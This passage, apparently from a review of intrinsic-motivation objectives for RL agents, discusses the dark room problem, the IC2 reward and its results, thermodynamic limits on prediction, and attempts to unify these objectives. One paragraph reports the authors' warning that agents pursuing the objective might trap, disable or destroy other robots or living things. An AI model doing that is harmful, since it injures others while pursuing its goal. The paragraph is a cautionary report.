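A preference for varied sequences would keep the agent moving, and the framework allows preferences over whole courses of events. The full answer to the dark room problem is therefore that the agent leaves if its preferences favor leaving. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* points out that such preferences are built into the agent but in practice work much like a reward chosen by a designer. It adds that the theory does not need a separate preference distribution, because the agent's general model of what it observes can serve instead. The agent's preferences then depend on what it has come to expect of the world.

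### Agents that stabilise what they cannot see

An agent can reduce its surprise by avoiding unpredictable things, because its score covers only what it observes. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues trained agents to reduce their uncertainty about things outside their view as well. They describe an agent in a field with a goat. If the agent only wants its next observation to be predictable, it avoids the goat. If it wants to be certain about the state of the world, it keeps an eye on the goat. If it wants the world to remain in a few states, it builds a fence around the goat. By contrast, the maximum-occupancy agent that counted state entropy left its pet's fence open.

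Their agents see through a camera with a limited view. A neural network turns the record into a belief, a probability distribution over hidden states that includes objects out of sight. The stated aim is to minimise the entropy of the belief averaged over an episode. The reward, called IC2, compares the present belief with the average so far:

r = −D(present belief ‖ average belief).

The network cannot represent moving objects that the agent has never encountered. The agent that reduces entropy therefore depends on a second policy, which collects data wherever several versions of the model disagree. This approximates seeking information gain.

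One test world had an empty dark room and a busy room with two moving particles, which the agent could stop permanently by tagging them. Another was a three-dimensional room with a bouncing box. In the last, monsters approached an agent that could turn and shoot. After 5 million steps of training, averages over three training runs with 50 test episodes each were:

| Objective | Particles stopped | Time box captured | Monsters shot |
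|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Unsurprising beliefs plus information gain | 92% | 84% | 0 |
| Unsurprising beliefs alone | 50% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Information gain alone | 0% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Unsurprising observations | 25% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random actions | 61% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Expert with privileged information | 98% | 95% | 28.0 |

Agents trained to seek unsurprising observations often hid in the dark room, as the objection predicts. Those trained to seek information gain watched the particles without stopping them. IC2 did about as well as the expert in two of the three worlds, without any external reward. Rhinehart and colleagues also say that IC2 combined with information gain achieved control in every environment, but that combination shot no monsters. The competing methods were weak baselines, since neither empowerment nor avoiding surprising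 observations stopped as many particles as random actions did.

The reward also differs from the stated aim in the dark room. Suppose a single particle can be in four places. An agent that has stopped the particle always knows where it is, so the agent's average belief has an entropy of 0 bits. If an agent sits in the dark and always considers the four places equally likely, its average belief has an entropy of 2 bits. The first agent meets the stated aim better, but IC2 gives both the highest possible score, 0, because each agent's present belief equals its average belief.

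An objective that scores only how unsurprising the belief is would distinguish between the two agents, but it did worse in all three worlds. Rhinehart and colleagues think the extra term in IC2, which favours uncertain beliefs, encouraged exploration. The experiments show that such agents can learn to control what they cannot see, but they don't rule out staying in a dark room as an optimal behaviour.

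Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots successfully pursuing this objective in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, since a disabled robot is easy to predict. An agent among living things might trap or destroy them, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty further.

### Whether prediction pays in energy

*Information is Power* compares its agents to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules and can then extract work from the resulting order. The paper calls the connection informal. If predicting generally yielded usable energy, organisms would have a physical reason to do it. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) worked out when it does.

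In their model a small physical system carries each reading to the agent. The agent turns the reading into an action on the same carrier and sends it back. A carrier in a known state is a resource, because an agent can extract work while letting it become random. By the second law of thermodynamics, the average work per step is at most

H(A | M) − H(S | M),

where M is the agent's memory. The unit is the work available from one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The agent gains when it can predict the reading and cannot predict, from its memory, the action that it sends back.

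When actions have no effect on later readings, the best agent with any given amount of memory must predict as well as that memory allows and randomise its actions. In a stream where 0 always follows 1, and either symbol is equally likely to follow 0, an agent that remembers the last symbol can extract 1/3 of a unit per step, while an agent without memory can extract only 0.08.

Feedback changes this result. In the world that Fiderer and colleagues use for their proof, action 0 always produces reading 0, and action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. To predict as well as possible, the agent must remember which action it sent. But then its memory determines the action, so H(A | M) is 0 and the work cannot be positive, even if the agent chooses its actions at random. An agent that forgets its actions and chooses 0 with probability 0.71 extracts 0.27 units, the most that any agent can.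 One that forgets its actions and chooses both equally often extracts 0.19.

Prediction and energy efficiency provably conflict in some worlds, but not in all. In another family of worlds, prediction is optimal when actions have either no influence or full control, though numerical searches found a conflict when actions have partial influence. The thermodynamic bounds describe ideal machinery built for a known environment and leave out the energy that brains and muscles use. An animal also gets far more energy from food than it could from the order in its sensory signals. The second law is therefore a reason for a passive observer to predict, but not for agents in general.

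### Schemes that unite the objectives

The choice among these objectives would matter less if they were all versions of one principle. The most careful proposal for unifying them is in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, which separates parts that active inference usually combines. The agent first computes, for every possible sequence of actions, a distribution over future sensor readings, hidden states and unknown features of the world. A motivation function uses this distribution to score each sequence. A selection rule then picks the sequence with the best score, or chooses at random with better-scoring sequences more likely.

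The paper shows that empowerment, predictive information or information gain can replace expected free energy as the motivation function while the rest of active inference stays the same. The agent still pursues a different goal under each one. An expected sum of fixed rewards for sensor readings would also fit, since it too depends only on the predicted readings. The paper accordingly presents its condition on motivation functions as necessary but not sufficient.

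*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* makes the stronger claim that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy all maximise entropy under constraints. Part of this follows from the standard identity that mutual information is H(S) − H(S | A), so empowerment is high when sensor readings vary and the agent's actions determine them.

The step from there to active inference contains an error. The paper expresses the mutual information between a policy and a later observation as the entropy of the policy minus the entropy of the observation given the policy. This mixes two correct formulas and holds only when the policy and the observation have the same entropy. For random choices, it gives 1.58 bits in the dark room, where the true value is 0, and −0.42 bits in the noise room, although mutual information is never negative. The review's approximation with v = −1 produced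 the same numbers. The "free energy of empowerment" that the paper derives from this formula is therefore not a form of empowerment.

The general theme also excludes very little. Any probability distribution p has the highest entropy among all distributions q with the same average of −log₂ p, because the divergence of q from p cannot be negative. For example, if going left earns 1 and the other actions earn 0, an agent that goes left half the time and otherwise chooses evenly between right and stay maximises entropy among all policies that earn ½ on average. With a suitable constraint, one can describe any behaviour as maximising entropy, including the pursuit of reward. The content of each theory therefore lies in its constraints, and the theories disagree about which constraints apply.

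Da Costa and colleagues claim universality for active inference. Any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. Their key assumption is that a detailed enough description of the external course of events, w, determines everything the agent observes and does. It follows for any history h, and for the action a that belongs to w, that

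P(w | h) = P(w | a, h) P(a | h),

and hence

log₂ [ P(w | a, h) / P(w | h) ] = −log₂ P(a | h).

The average of the left-hand side is the risk, so the risk of an action equals its surprise. With a finite set of readings, the ambiguity is 0 because w determines them. Suppose an agent goes left three times in four and right otherwise, with distinct results for each. The risk is 0.42 bits for left and 2 bits for right, regardless of the agent's goal.

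Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(w | h) as the agent's preferences, but in this derivation it is the average course of events under the agent's own behaviour. The equation itself is only a theorem about probabilities. This interpretation has the same weakness as Ortega and Braun's conversion when the probabilities describe the agent's actual behaviour, because whatever the agent usually does then counts as preferred.
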